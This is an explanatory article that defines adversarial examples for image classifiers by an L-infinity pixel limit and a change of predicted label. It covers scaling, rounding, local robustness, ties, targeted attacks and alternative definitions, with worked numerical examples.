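# Adversarial examples defined by L-infinity distance and a change of predicted label

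## Images as lists of numbers, and the k-mutated image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a different answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and name what is in it. To study adversarial examples precisely, researchers have to define both a slight alteration and a different answer. In one very common definition, no pixel value may change by more than a number k, and the class that the program predicts must change. An image that meets the limit on pixel values is a k-mutated image of the original. If the predicted class changes as well, it is a k-adversarial example. One can study the limit on pixel values without choosing a classifier, and most of its properties follow from arithmetic.

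### Pixel values, scores and the predicted label

A computer stores a picture as a grid of pixels. Each pixel of a greyscale picture holds one number, its brightness, and each pixel of a colour picture holds three, for red, green and blue. With the usual 8 bits per number, every one of these pixel values is a whole number from 0 to 255, and a single step on that scale is a level. Read the values off in some fixed order and the picture becomes a list:

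x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_d), where each xᵢ is a whole number from 0 to 255.

The length d is the number of pixel values in an image, and each colour pixel has three. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, has d = 784. Inception v3, a network for ordinary photographs, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so d = 268,203.

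A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one score for each class it knows. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network is a function F with one output per class. A last step called softmax puts every output between 0 and 1 and makes them add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest score:

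f(x) = the class i for which F(x)ᵢ is largest.

The predicted label depends only on which class ranks highest. If a classifier whose only classes are cat and dog goes from 99% cat to 51% cat, its predicted label stays the same, but a further drop to 49% changes the label to dog. An exact tie needs a fixed rule, such as taking whichever class comes first in the list.

### How small changes became a subject

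Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a network that recognises a photograph can misclassify a near-copy of it. For a given picture x and a wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network classify x + r as l, while keeping the pixel values of x + r inside the permitted range (0 to 1 on their scale). They measured the size of r by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Finding the exact minimum is hard in general, so they used an optimisation routine that traded the size of r against a penalty for how far the network's output was from l.

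For every network and picture tried, the search found a changed picture that was hard to tell from the original by eye. It turned a varied set of pictures into ones that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two levels out of 255. Although such pictures are close to the originals, random noise is very unlikely to produce them. One small digit-reading network got every picture wrong after tailored changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel value, but random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

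In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the 2013 paper. He notes that Battista Biggio and colleagues had published gradient-based attacks earlier that year.

Szegedy and colleagues measured change by Euclidean length. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for limiting the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change at any single pixel value. Part of their case was that an 8-bit picture discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier has no reason to treat two inputs differently if they differ by less than that at every pixel value. Taken literally, this argument covers only changes smaller than one level, so it doesn't justify a limit of 8 levels.

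Their other argument is stronger. It uses a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel value changes by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring sign. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8 levels raises the total by 24,576 times m. For the same ε, the effect on the total grows with the number of pixel values.

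Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes the network's training error J (a number that is high when the network does badly on the correct class y) and works out, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower that error. Then it moves every pixel value by exactly ε in the harmful direction:

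change = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

On MNIST with ε = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, this one step gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a stronger type of network one of 89.4%. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) observes that giving every pixel value the same limit, as this step does, amounts to measuring change by L-infinity distance.

Later work mostly kept L-infinity distance. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues treated robustness as a contest over a stated set of allowed changes, which they defined as everything within a fixed L-infinity distance. They described this distance as a natural notion and left richer measures of likeness to future research. Carlini and Wagner declined to judge which distance is best and built attacks for the three already in use. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial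 Robustness?* (2021) describes CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8 levels as the most commonly reported task on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by robustness. So L-infinity is widely used partly because of the arguments for it, and probably at least as much because it allows an attack that needs little computation and because researchers need comparable numbers.

### The definition

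For two pictures x and x′ of the same size, the L-infinity distance is the largest difference at any single pixel value:

‖x − x′‖∞ = max(|x₁ − x′₁|, …, |x_d − x′_d|).

Let k be a non-negative integer. An image x′ is a k-mutated image of x if every x′ᵢ is an integer from 0 to 255 and ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ k. Most papers write ε for this limit.

For example, let x = (3, 130, 200, 253) be a four-pixel greyscale image, and let k = 8. The first pixel can then take values from 0 to 11, the second from 122 to 138, the third from 192 to 208, and the last from 245 to 255. The first and last ranges are shorter because brightness must stay between 0 and 255. There are therefore 12 × 17 × 17 × 11 = 38,148 k-mutated images, including x itself.

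Picture a = (11, 122, 203, 255) differs from x by 8, 8, 3 and 2, so it is an 8-mutated image even though every pixel has changed. Picture b = (3, 130, 209, 253) differs from x at only one pixel, but by 9, so it is not an 8-mutated image.

Attack programs often overshoot these limits and then cut back. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, give the operation for one pixel value as

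min{255, xᵢ + ε, max{0, xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ}},

where x′ᵢ is the value that the attack proposed. If an attack on the four-pixel picture proposes 215 for the third pixel, the formula returns 208, the edge of the permitted range. A proposed 260 for the last pixel comes back as 255, the brightest value there is.

The relation is symmetric because |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| does not depend on the order of the two images. If x′ is a k-mutated image of x, then x is a k-mutated image of x′, and the definition does not treat either as the "real" one. Any k-mutated image also qualifies for every larger k, so every 3-mutated image of x is also an 8-mutated image of x. At k = 0 the only k-mutated image of x is x itself, and at k = 255 every image of the same size qualifies.

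The relation is not transitive. For example, with k = 8, a flat grey picture at level 108 is a k-mutated image of flat grey pictures at levels 100 and 116, but those two are 16 levels apart and so are not k-mutated images of each other. In general, two steps of at most k can produce a distance of up to 2k, and enough steps can link any picture to any other.

### Which scale the number refers to

Papers state the limit either in levels or as a fraction of the full range, so k = 8 and ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031 mean the same thing. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes ε = 8 as a common choice for colours that run from 0 to 255, intended to make the change hardly visible to a person. Kurakin and colleagues went up to 16 levels on ordinary photographs, reasoning that people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Goodfellow has since argued that the limit should be as large as possible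 while the picture still belongs to the same class, whether or not people can see the change. In his view, the point is to test the classifier on as many pictures as possible whose label one can safely copy from the original.

Problems arise when the number refers to another scale. Networks rarely take raw levels, so Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, describe a practical classifier as a normaliser that rescales the levels, followed by a network that works on the result. They found no standard normaliser, and quote three from widely used software. The table adds the plain 0-to-1 scale for comparison.

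| What the network receives for level i | Size of a change of 8 levels |
|---|---|
| i/255 | 0.031 |
| i/255 − 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 2i/255 − 1 | 0.063 |
| i − mean | 8 |

Applying a limit of 0.031 to a network that expects inputs from −1 to 1 tests k = 4, not the k = 8 it would test on a 0-to-1 scale. In an early example, Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated their method on a photograph with ε = 0.007, and explained that this equals one level after the conversion that their network, GoogLeNet, applies. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.007 would be nearly two levels. Some software also divides each colour channel by its own standard deviation, so a single limit on the rescaled values permits a different number of levels in red than in blue.

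Resizing changes the meaning of the limit more thoroughly. Suppose a program shrinks a picture by averaging each block of four pixels into one. If no pixel changes by more than 8 levels before the shrinking, none will afterwards, since an average cannot change by more than the values that go into it. But a limit of 8 on the shrunken picture does not limit the original pixels to 8. If one pixel in a block changes by 32 levels and the other three stay the same, the average changes by only 8. If one goes up by 50 and another goes down by 50, the average does not change at all. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the limit applied before or after resizing.

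### The size and shape of the ball

The k-mutated images of x form the ball of radius k around x. A pixel value that is at least k levels away from both 0 and 255 has 2k + 1 options: k below, k above, and no change. The ball therefore holds at most (2k + 1)^d images. For a CIFAR-10 image and k = 8, that is 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. A completely black image, which can only get brighter, has 9³⁰⁷² ≈ 10²⁹³¹ k-mutated images, which is still too many to check one at a time.

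However, there are 256³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour pictures of that size, so the ball contains only about one in every 10³⁶¹⁸ of them.

Despite its name, the ball is a cube, or a box where 0 or 255 cuts it short, because each pixel value can move anywhere within its own interval regardless of the others. In three dimensions, the corners of a cube are not much further from the centre than the faces are, but in 3,072 dimensions they are much further. Changing one pixel value by 8 puts the picture on a face, at a Euclidean distance of 8 levels from the original, while changing every pixel value by 8 puts it at a corner, 8 × √3072 or about 443 levels away. If nothing cuts the cube short, it has 2³⁰⁷² corners, one for each pattern of increases and decreases. The fast gradient sign method moves to one of these corners, provided no component of the gradient is exactly zero.

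Most images in the cube are also far from its center, x. If we pick an image uniformly at random from the full cube, its Euclidean distance from x will be close to 272 levels. The chance that none of its 3,072 values differs from x by the maximum allowed is (15/17)³⁰⁷², or roughly one in 10¹⁶⁷, so virtually every k-mutated image has at least one value at that limit.

Even the smallest ball, of radius 1, can contain adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner caused Inception v3 to misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which keeps the image within that ball.

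### What other distances would allow

L-infinity belongs to a family of distances that combine the individual changes in different ways. The choice of distance determines which of the four-pixel pictures, a or b, is closer to x.

| Distance from x | How to compute it | Picture a | Picture b | What a small allowance permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | count the changed values | 4 | 1 | a few specks of any colour |
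| L1 | add up the sizes of the changes | 21 | 9 | a few strong marks, or a very faint change all over |
| L2 (Euclidean) | square the changes, add, take the root | 11.9 | 9 | faint grain all over, with room for a strong mark if it is tiny |
| L-infinity | take the largest change | 8 | 9 | faint change everywhere, no strong mark anywhere |

Picture b is closer by every measure except L-infinity. (For colour pictures the L0 count depends on a convention. Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels, so repainting one pixel costs 1, while some other authors count each colour channel and arrive at 3.)

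Of the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity distances, only L-infinity can allow a faint change at every point while ruling out a strong mark. For an L2 limit to include the whole cube for k = 8 on a CIFAR-10 picture, it must be about 443 levels, the distance to the corners. Turning a single pixel from black to white is an L2 change of 255 × √3, about 442, so the same limit permits one white dot on a black ground. An L1 limit must be 8 × 3,072 = 24,576 levels, which is enough to turn 32 pixels, a whole row of the picture, from black to white. An L0 limit must be all 3,072 values, which permits every picture. L-infinity also allows changes that nobody would call noise, such as making the entire picture 8 levels brighter.

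In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow used handwritten digits to argue for this trade-off. Among MNIST digits (without the 1s, many of which look like 7s), the closest pair from different classes by L2 distance is a 4 and a 9, which are 2.83 apart on the 0-to-1 scale. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel of a 4 leaves it a 4, but moves it 4.8 from the original. L2 therefore counts harmless noise as a bigger change than turning one digit into another, and L0 and L1 have the same defect. By L-infinity, the noisy 4 is 0.3 from the original and the closest pair from different classes is 0.76 apart, so the harmless change is the smaller one. Limiting the change to each pixel prevents an attacker from spending the whole allowance on a few pixels to draw or erase a stroke.

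The comparison is slightly biased, though, because noise spread evenly over the whole picture is the kind of change that gives the smallest L-infinity distance. MNIST images are also almost purely black and white, so a change of class nearly always requires some pixel to go most of the way from one to the other. The same isn't true of photographs, and Goodfellow says the choice of distance depends heavily on the application. How well any of these distances matches what people see is a separate question.

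### Rounding to whole levels

The pixel values of a k-mutated image must be whole levels, but much of the research doesn't require this. Optimisation methods work with fractions, so many attacks search through real-valued images and round the result later, if at all. Common file formats cannot store fractions of a level. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists JPEG, PNG and BMP as formats that store whole numbers. Some formats, such as TIFF and OpenEXR, can store fractions, but people working on image classification seldom use them.

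The four-pixel picture x = (3, 130, 200, 253), whose values add up to 586, shows why this matters. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "dark" if its values total at most 587 and "bright" otherwise. An attack that adds 0.3 to every value raises the total to 587.2 and changes the label to "bright". But saving the result rounds each value back to the original, so the file contains exactly x, and the classifier labels it "dark" again.

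Large changes mostly survive rounding, since it moves each pixel value by at most half a level. Rounding is most likely to undo attacks that search for the smallest possible change, because these stop just past the border between two classes and rounding can push the image back across it, as *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains. Carlini and Wagner expected rounding to degrade their results only slightly. They repaired the damage by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and counted an attack as successful only if it worked after rounding.

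Bu and colleagues ran 20 published tools with default settings, on ImageNet photographs or MNIST digits, and compared each tool's success rate before and after conversion to whole levels. The rate fell for 14 of the 20. For Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, run without the repair step, it fell from 100% to 10%. For DeepFool, which also searches for the nearest border, it fell from 100% to 23%. For the fast gradient sign method, it fell only from 98.61% to 98.58%. This small loss occurred because the method's limit of 0.3 equals 76.5 levels, and it disappeared when they set the limit to 76 levels.

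Kurakin and colleagues' iterative method changes pixel values by one whole level at a time, and all of its successful adversarial examples still worked after rounding. Another software package runs the same method, then moves the result back towards the original image until it is right at the border where the predicted label changes. With that feature switched on, 90% of the successful examples stopped working after rounding.

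These figures cannot be used to rank the attacks, because the tools came with different networks and data, and the ImageNet tests used only 100 photographs. But they suggest that some published success rates describe images that cannot be saved in an ordinary file. Zhu and colleagues found a similar result five years later on Inception v3. After rounding, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 24.59% of photographs and projected gradient descent, an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, on 96.07%, with a generous limit of 0.3. When the decimals were dropped instead, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 82%. This is probably because rounding to the nearest level erases any change smaller than half a level, whereas dropping the decimals turns a small decrease into a full step down.

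As long as k is a whole number, rounding never takes a picture out of the ball, because a value within k levels of xᵢ is still within k levels after it is rounded to the nearest whole number. But rounding can change the label. Every k-mutated image lies inside the solid cube of real-valued pictures, so a proof that the label stays the same throughout the cube covers all of them. If the label does change at some point in the cube, there may still be no whole-level picture nearby whose label also changes.

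## The k-adversarial example as a change of predicted label

In symbols, a valid image x′ is k-adversarial for x under a classifier f if

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ k and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The distance condition depends only on the pixel values of the two images, so the result is the same for every classifier. The label condition requires only that the classifier predicts different labels for the two images. This is easy to meet on its own, since almost any photograph of a truck will get a different label from a photograph of a cat. Adversarial examples are surprising because a single image meets both conditions.

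Neither condition depends on where x′ came from. A k-mutated image with a different predicted label is k-adversarial whether sensor noise in a camera or an attacker produced it.

### Local robustness

An image x is locally robust at k if it has no k-adversarial example, or equivalently if

f(x′) = f(x) for every k-mutated image x′ of x.

*The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) uses the same two terms with ε in place of k. An input is ε-robust if it has no ε-adversarial example.

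A single k-adversarial example disproves local robustness. If a search finds none, that establishes robustness only if the search covered the whole ball. The ball around a photograph contains too many images to check one by one, so establishing robustness there takes a mathematical proof.

Robustness is "local" when it concerns a single image. It also depends on the classifier, and similar classifiers can differ a lot. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST digits, changing only the random seed. All ten were about 99.5% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then tried to prove each network locally robust at 100 test digits, with ε = 0.007. They succeeded for 54.3% of the digits on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Some of that spread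 may come from how hard each network is to analyse, since the proof program had five minutes per digit and an unfinished proof counted as a failure.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier with two classes, A and B, gives a four-pixel image the score

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + 3x₄ − 472,

and predicts A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The image x = (100, 50, 80, 90) scores 200 − 50 + 80 + 270 − 472 = 28, so its predicted label is A.

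An attacker can lower the score by darkening the three pixels with positive weights and brightening the second, whose weight is negative. Changing every pixel by k levels this way lowers the score by 2k + k + k + 3k = 7k.

| k | Lowest-scoring image in the ball | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (97, 53, 77, 87) | 7 |
| 4 | (96, 54, 76, 86) | 0, a tie |
| 5 | (95, 55, 75, 85) | −7, so the label is B |

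So x is locally robust at k = 3 but not at k = 5, even though more than 99% of the images in the ball of radius 5 keep the label A. Of the 11⁴ = 14,641 images in that ball, 64 have negative scores and another 31 tie.

The same reasoning works for any linear score with weights w₁, …, w_d. If pixel value i changes by δᵢ, the score changes by w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. Since no δᵢ can be larger than k in either direction, the score can change by at most k × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|), and moving every value by k in the harmful direction achieves exactly that. The label can therefore change once

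k > |s(x)| / (|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

In the example, the right-hand side is 28/7 = 4. The formula assumes that every pixel value can change by the full k without going below 0 or above 255. A completely black pixel with a positive weight cannot get darker, so it cannot help lower the score, and the attacker may need a larger k. Rounding does not affect the result here, because for a whole-number k the lowest-scoring image has whole-number pixel values.

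### Why aligned changes add up and random ones cancel

Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures has 3,072 weights, each 1 or −1, and gives a picture a score of 2,000. Changing every pixel value by one level in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 3,072, so the label changes at k = 1.

Random noise affects the score far less than aligned changes do. Suppose we ignore the limits at 0 and 255 and change each pixel value by a random whole number from −8 to 8. Some changes raise the score and others lower it, so the standard deviation of the total is only about 272. A drop of 2,000 is more than seven standard deviations and happens less than once in a trillion tries. No realistic number of tests with this noise would be likely to change the label, even though aligned changes of one level per pixel value (k = 1) do change it. Doubling the number of pixel values doubles the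 effect of aligned changes but multiplies the typical effect of random ones by only √2, or about 1.4.

A large number of pixels doesn't by itself make a classifier fragile. If every pixel value in a picture is 40 levels on the A side of the border, the score also grows with the number of pixels, and the threshold stays at 40 levels whatever the picture's size. The threshold is small when the score is small compared with the sum of the weights. This happens when some pixels favour A and others B, so that much of their evidence cancels, while the attacker's changes all favour the same class. For a neural network, the calculation holds only approximately and over small distances.

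Because harmful changes can be so rare, some researchers measure how often random changes alter the label. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) call a point stable if random noise of a given strength leaves its label unchanged with at least a chosen probability. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare 229 trained models by a similar measure, the probability that the prediction stays correct under random changes. They argue that many applications only need to keep the risk of error below an acceptable level. That seems right for sensor noise, but an attacker who can search the ball needs only one of the 64 images. In their comparison, training against worst-case changes usually also improved resistance to random changes, but training against random changes did not reliably protect models from the worst case.

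### Ties between top scores

At k = 4 in the linear example, whether x is locally robust depends on how the classifier labels a score of exactly 0. If ties go to A, x is locally robust at 4, but if they go to B, (96, 54, 76, 86) is a 4-adversarial example. Bell and colleagues point out that the operation that picks the highest score strictly returns a set of classes, which has more than one member when there is a tie. A fixed tie-breaking rule gives every image exactly one label, so the definition also covers ties.

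Papers that work with scores instead of labels differ in how they treat ties. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) requires the original class to score strictly higher than every other class throughout the ball, so a tie counts as a failure of robustness. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) requires only that no other class scores higher, so it allows ties. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) requires a strictly higher score in one definition and allows a tie in another.

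If an attack's search stops exactly on the border between two classes, the attacker can enlarge the change a little to cross it. ADef (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) is an attack that bends a picture slightly instead of adding to its pixel values. When its search stops on the border, the program enlarges the whole change by 20% for MNIST digits and 10% for ordinary photographs.

Exact ties are unlikely when scores have many decimal places. They are more plausible when a network's last layer gives each class a whole-number score, as in the traffic-sign classifiers that Postovan and Erașcu (2023) describe in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*. Near-ties can also be a problem because computers round intermediate results, so two machines running the same network may rank two almost equal scores differently.

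Such disagreements arose in a yearly contest for programs that prove or disprove robustness. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some programs submitted counterexamples whose outputs were missing or differed from the organisers' own calculation. The organisers discarded all the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the images with one standard piece of software. In a borderline case, therefore, f has to mean a network together with the software and hardware that run it.

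### The smallest label-changing distance

Since an adversarial example at one k also works at every larger k, a single number describes how x fares at all of them:

k*(x) = the smallest ‖x − x′‖∞ over all valid images x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The image is locally robust at k exactly when k is less than k*(x). In the linear example, k*(x) is 5 if ties go to A and 4 if they go to B. If k is a whole number of levels from 1 to 255, binary search can find k*(x) with at most eight checks of local robustness, although each check may be very hard to carry out.

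Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, use a closely related number, the critical ε, which is the largest safe distance. When pixel values can be fractions, this number and k*(x) are practically indistinguishable. When they must be whole levels, the largest safe k is one less than k*(x). Other papers call the largest safe distance the adversarial radius or the maximum perturbation bound, and call the smallest label-changing distance the minimum adversarial distortion.

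Bosman and colleagues argue that recording only a pass or fail at one fixed distance leaves out too much information. Two networks may pass on equally many images at k = 8, while most images have k*(x) = 9 for one network and 30 for the other. They estimated the critical ε of many digits for 12 MNIST networks. For 11 of the networks, the values fitted a log-normal distribution, in which most values are fairly small and a few are much larger. Digits that were fragile for one network tended to be fragile for the others, with some exceptions. The adversarial examples they found for the same digit differed between networks and often belonged to different classes.

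### Targeted and untargeted changes

Any new label satisfies the definition, so the attack is untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t in advance and succeeds only if f(x′) = t. Szegedy and colleagues used targeted attacks to make a network classify images as ostriches. Every successful targeted attack also counts as an untargeted success, but an untargeted attack can also succeed by producing a wrong class other than t. With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same.

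An image is locally robust exactly when the network assigns no image in the ball around it to a different class, so for a ten-class network one can replace the untargeted question with nine targeted ones, one for each other class. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) describes the targeted question of whether the ball contains an image for which class t has the highest score.

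The class that the label can be changed to with the smallest k may not be the one with the second-highest score. For a linear classifier with several classes, class j overtakes the predicted class c once k exceeds the gap between their scores divided by the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. Suppose the second-placed class scores 10 points below c and the absolute differences between their weights sum to 2, while the third-placed class scores 12 points below c and the differences sum to 6. Changing the label to the second-placed class takes more than 5 levels, while changing it to the third-placed class takes just over 2.

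ADef can allow for this by finding, at each step, which of several candidate labels needs the smallest change. In one demonstration, Alaifari and colleagues deformed a handwritten 9 to make a network classify it as each of the other digits. The label 4 required shifting parts of the image by at most 0.57 pixels, while the label 1 required shifts of up to 2.53 pixels.

### Which of the two images is at fault?

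Like the k-mutated relation, the k-adversarial relation is symmetric, so if x′ is k-adversarial for x, then x is k-adversarial for x′. In the linear example, the original image (100, 50, 80, 90) is a 5-adversarial example for (95, 55, 75, 85), which has the label B.

The smallest distance that changes the label can differ between an image and its adversarial example. If ties go to A, an attacker needs 5 levels to change the label of x, but only 1 level to change the label of (95, 55, 75, 85), whose score of −7 is much closer to the border. Adversarial examples are often closer to the border because many attacks stop soon after crossing it, though the definition does not require this. Bell and colleagues measured how much random noise an image tolerates before its label becomes unstable. For large networks on MNIST and ImageNet, adversarial images tolerated much less than natural ones.

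A k-adversarial example can be labelled correctly, although the word "adversarial" suggests a mistake. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, but labels it as a cat after a change of 2 levels. The changed image is 2-adversarial, although its new label is correct. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, raise this case and ask whether the original should then be treated as the "adversarial" point relative to the changed image. Their own definition avoids the problem by requiring the classifier to label x correctly and x′ incorrectly. This removes the symmetry between x and x′, but it requires knowing the correct label.

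If both images show the same thing and only one label is right for it, a change of predicted label means that at least one of the predictions is wrong. The labels alone are not enough to tell which one, and both may be wrong.

### Confidence, severity and similar classes

The label condition ignores any loss of confidence that leaves the top class in place, although a person relying on the classifier might care more about a large loss like that than about a small one that changes the label. Some attacks aim for more than a change of label. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting, κ, for how far the target class's raw score, before softmax, should exceed the next-highest score. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) set κ to 20 in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. A lead of 20 makes the target class's probability about 485 million times that of the next-highest class.

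The definition also treats all wrong labels alike, so confusing two similar dog breeds counts as much as confusing a dog with a truck. Of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 130 are kinds of dog or related animals. To find out how often attacks end in a related class, Ozbulak and colleagues took 19,025 photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly. They attacked each photograph using one network and tested the result on the others, which gave them 289,244 adversarial examples. In 71.1% of cases, the new label was among the five that the tested network ranked highest for the unchanged photograph, and in 59.6% it was among the top three.

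The new label also often belonged to the same group of animals. The last column below gives the share expected if the wrong class were picked at random from the other 999.

| Group | Classes in the group | New label in the same group | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

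Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that many of these successes are plausible confusions. They made the images on one network and tested them on another, and their L-infinity attack had a limit of 38 levels, so the shares could be different for direct attacks at k = 8. Their results also describe the labels that the images happened to receive, but an attacker who wants a dog classified as a truck can aim for that label.

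*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) accounts for this in its choice of targets. For each class, it finds the most similar and least similar other classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree by meaning, and uses them as reference targets. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) sorts the classes into broad groups and reserves the term "hierarchical adversarial example" for images misclassified into a different group, arguing that such mistakes have much worse consequences.

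Zhang and Evans let the user decide which changes of class matter. The user fills in a table with a row for each original class and a column for each new one, entering the harm done by each change. For a malware detector, the entry for "malicious to harmless" would be high and the reverse low. In the simplest version, every entry is 0 or 1, and an image counts as robust if no image in its ball is classified as a class marked 1 in its row. If every change of class is marked 1, this is the same as ordinary robustness. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with such a table made far fewer of the marked errors, with about the same accuracy on unperturbed images. Zhang and Evans admit that errors on these datasets have no obvious security consequences, so they had to invent the tables.

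### Robustness for several top labels

Sometimes two labels are equally acceptable, for example when a satellite image shows both a highway and a pasture. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, therefore consider the set of the m highest-scoring classes. (They write k for this number, but here k is already the pixel limit.) An image is top-m robust if this set stays the same throughout the ball, even if the order of the classes within it changes.

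Suppose a network gives a photograph the scores leopard 9.0, jaguar 8.8, house cat 3.0 and truck 1.0, and no score can change by more than 1 inside the ball. Leopard and jaguar may swap places, so this calculation can't show that the photograph is locally robust. But neither can fall below 7.8, and no other label can rise above 4.0, so the photograph is top-2 robust.

Top-2 robustness is not simply a weaker version of local robustness. With scores of 9.0, 4.0 and 3.8, the first class is safe, but the other two may swap, which would change the top-2 set. Leino and Fredrikson's relaxed version requires the image to be top-m robust for at least one m up to a chosen maximum. Every locally robust image passes, because m = 1 is allowed. (Their formula, read literally, lets m vary from one changed image to the next, but their explanation and their method both keep it fixed over the whole ball.)

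They also propose affinity robustness, in which the stable set must fall within a group of classes the user approved in advance. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, already sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups of five. The user could allow the label to change between leopard and jaguar but not between two road signs. These relaxed guarantees help only if whoever uses the answer can accept any label in the set. If a machine acts on the top label alone, an attacker can still change that label to another in the set.

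### Another meaning of "k-adversarial image"

*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) also defines a "k-adversarial image", but its k is a number of labels. A changed image is k-adversarial in this sense if the correct label is among the network's k highest-ranked labels for the original image but not for the changed one.

| | k as a pixel limit | k as a number of labels |
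|---|---|---|
| What k counts | levels by which a pixel value may change | top-ranked labels that must exclude the correct one |
| Label that matters | predicted label of the original | correct label of the original |
| Limit on pixel changes | k levels | none in the definition |
| Effect of a larger k | makes the attack easier | makes it harder to push the correct label out |

One image can have very different values of k in the two senses. Suppose changing a single pixel value by 100 levels moves the correct label from first place to second. The resulting image is 1-adversarial in Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's sense. If k is instead the limit on how much each pixel value can change, the image qualifies only when k is at least 100. Such cases arise because some of their attacks strongly change a single pixel or a small set of pixels.

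Stating the unit is the simplest way to avoid confusion. "Adversarial at L-infinity distance 8, in levels from 0 to 255" can only refer to pixel values, and "top-5 misclassification" can only refer to ranked labels. If a paper reports a "5-adversarial image" without a unit, readers can check whether it defines k by a distance or a ranking.

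## Three labels the new prediction can be compared with

The definition of a k-adversarial example compares two predictions and does not use the correct label. Many papers compare the new prediction with a correct label instead, often without mentioning that other definitions exist. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorted the definitions in use by which label they compare the new prediction with. If an attacker turns x into x′, a definition can compare the new prediction f(x′) with the old prediction f(x), the correct label of x, or the correct label of x′.

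Let c(x) be the correct label of x. For photographs, this is usually the label a person would give. The formulas below assume that every image has exactly one correct label. The risk at k is the probability that a randomly chosen image x has at least one successful x′ in its ball.

| Criterion | x′ is a success if | Risk at k |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Pr[some x′ in the ball of x has f(x′) ≠ f(x)] |
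| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | Pr[some x′ in the ball of x has f(x′) ≠ c(x)] |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Pr[some x′ in the ball of x has f(x′) ≠ c(x′)] |

Under the corrupted-instance criterion, the classifier must recover the original image's label from a corrupted copy. The error region is the set of images the classifier gets wrong, and an attacker succeeds by moving x into it.

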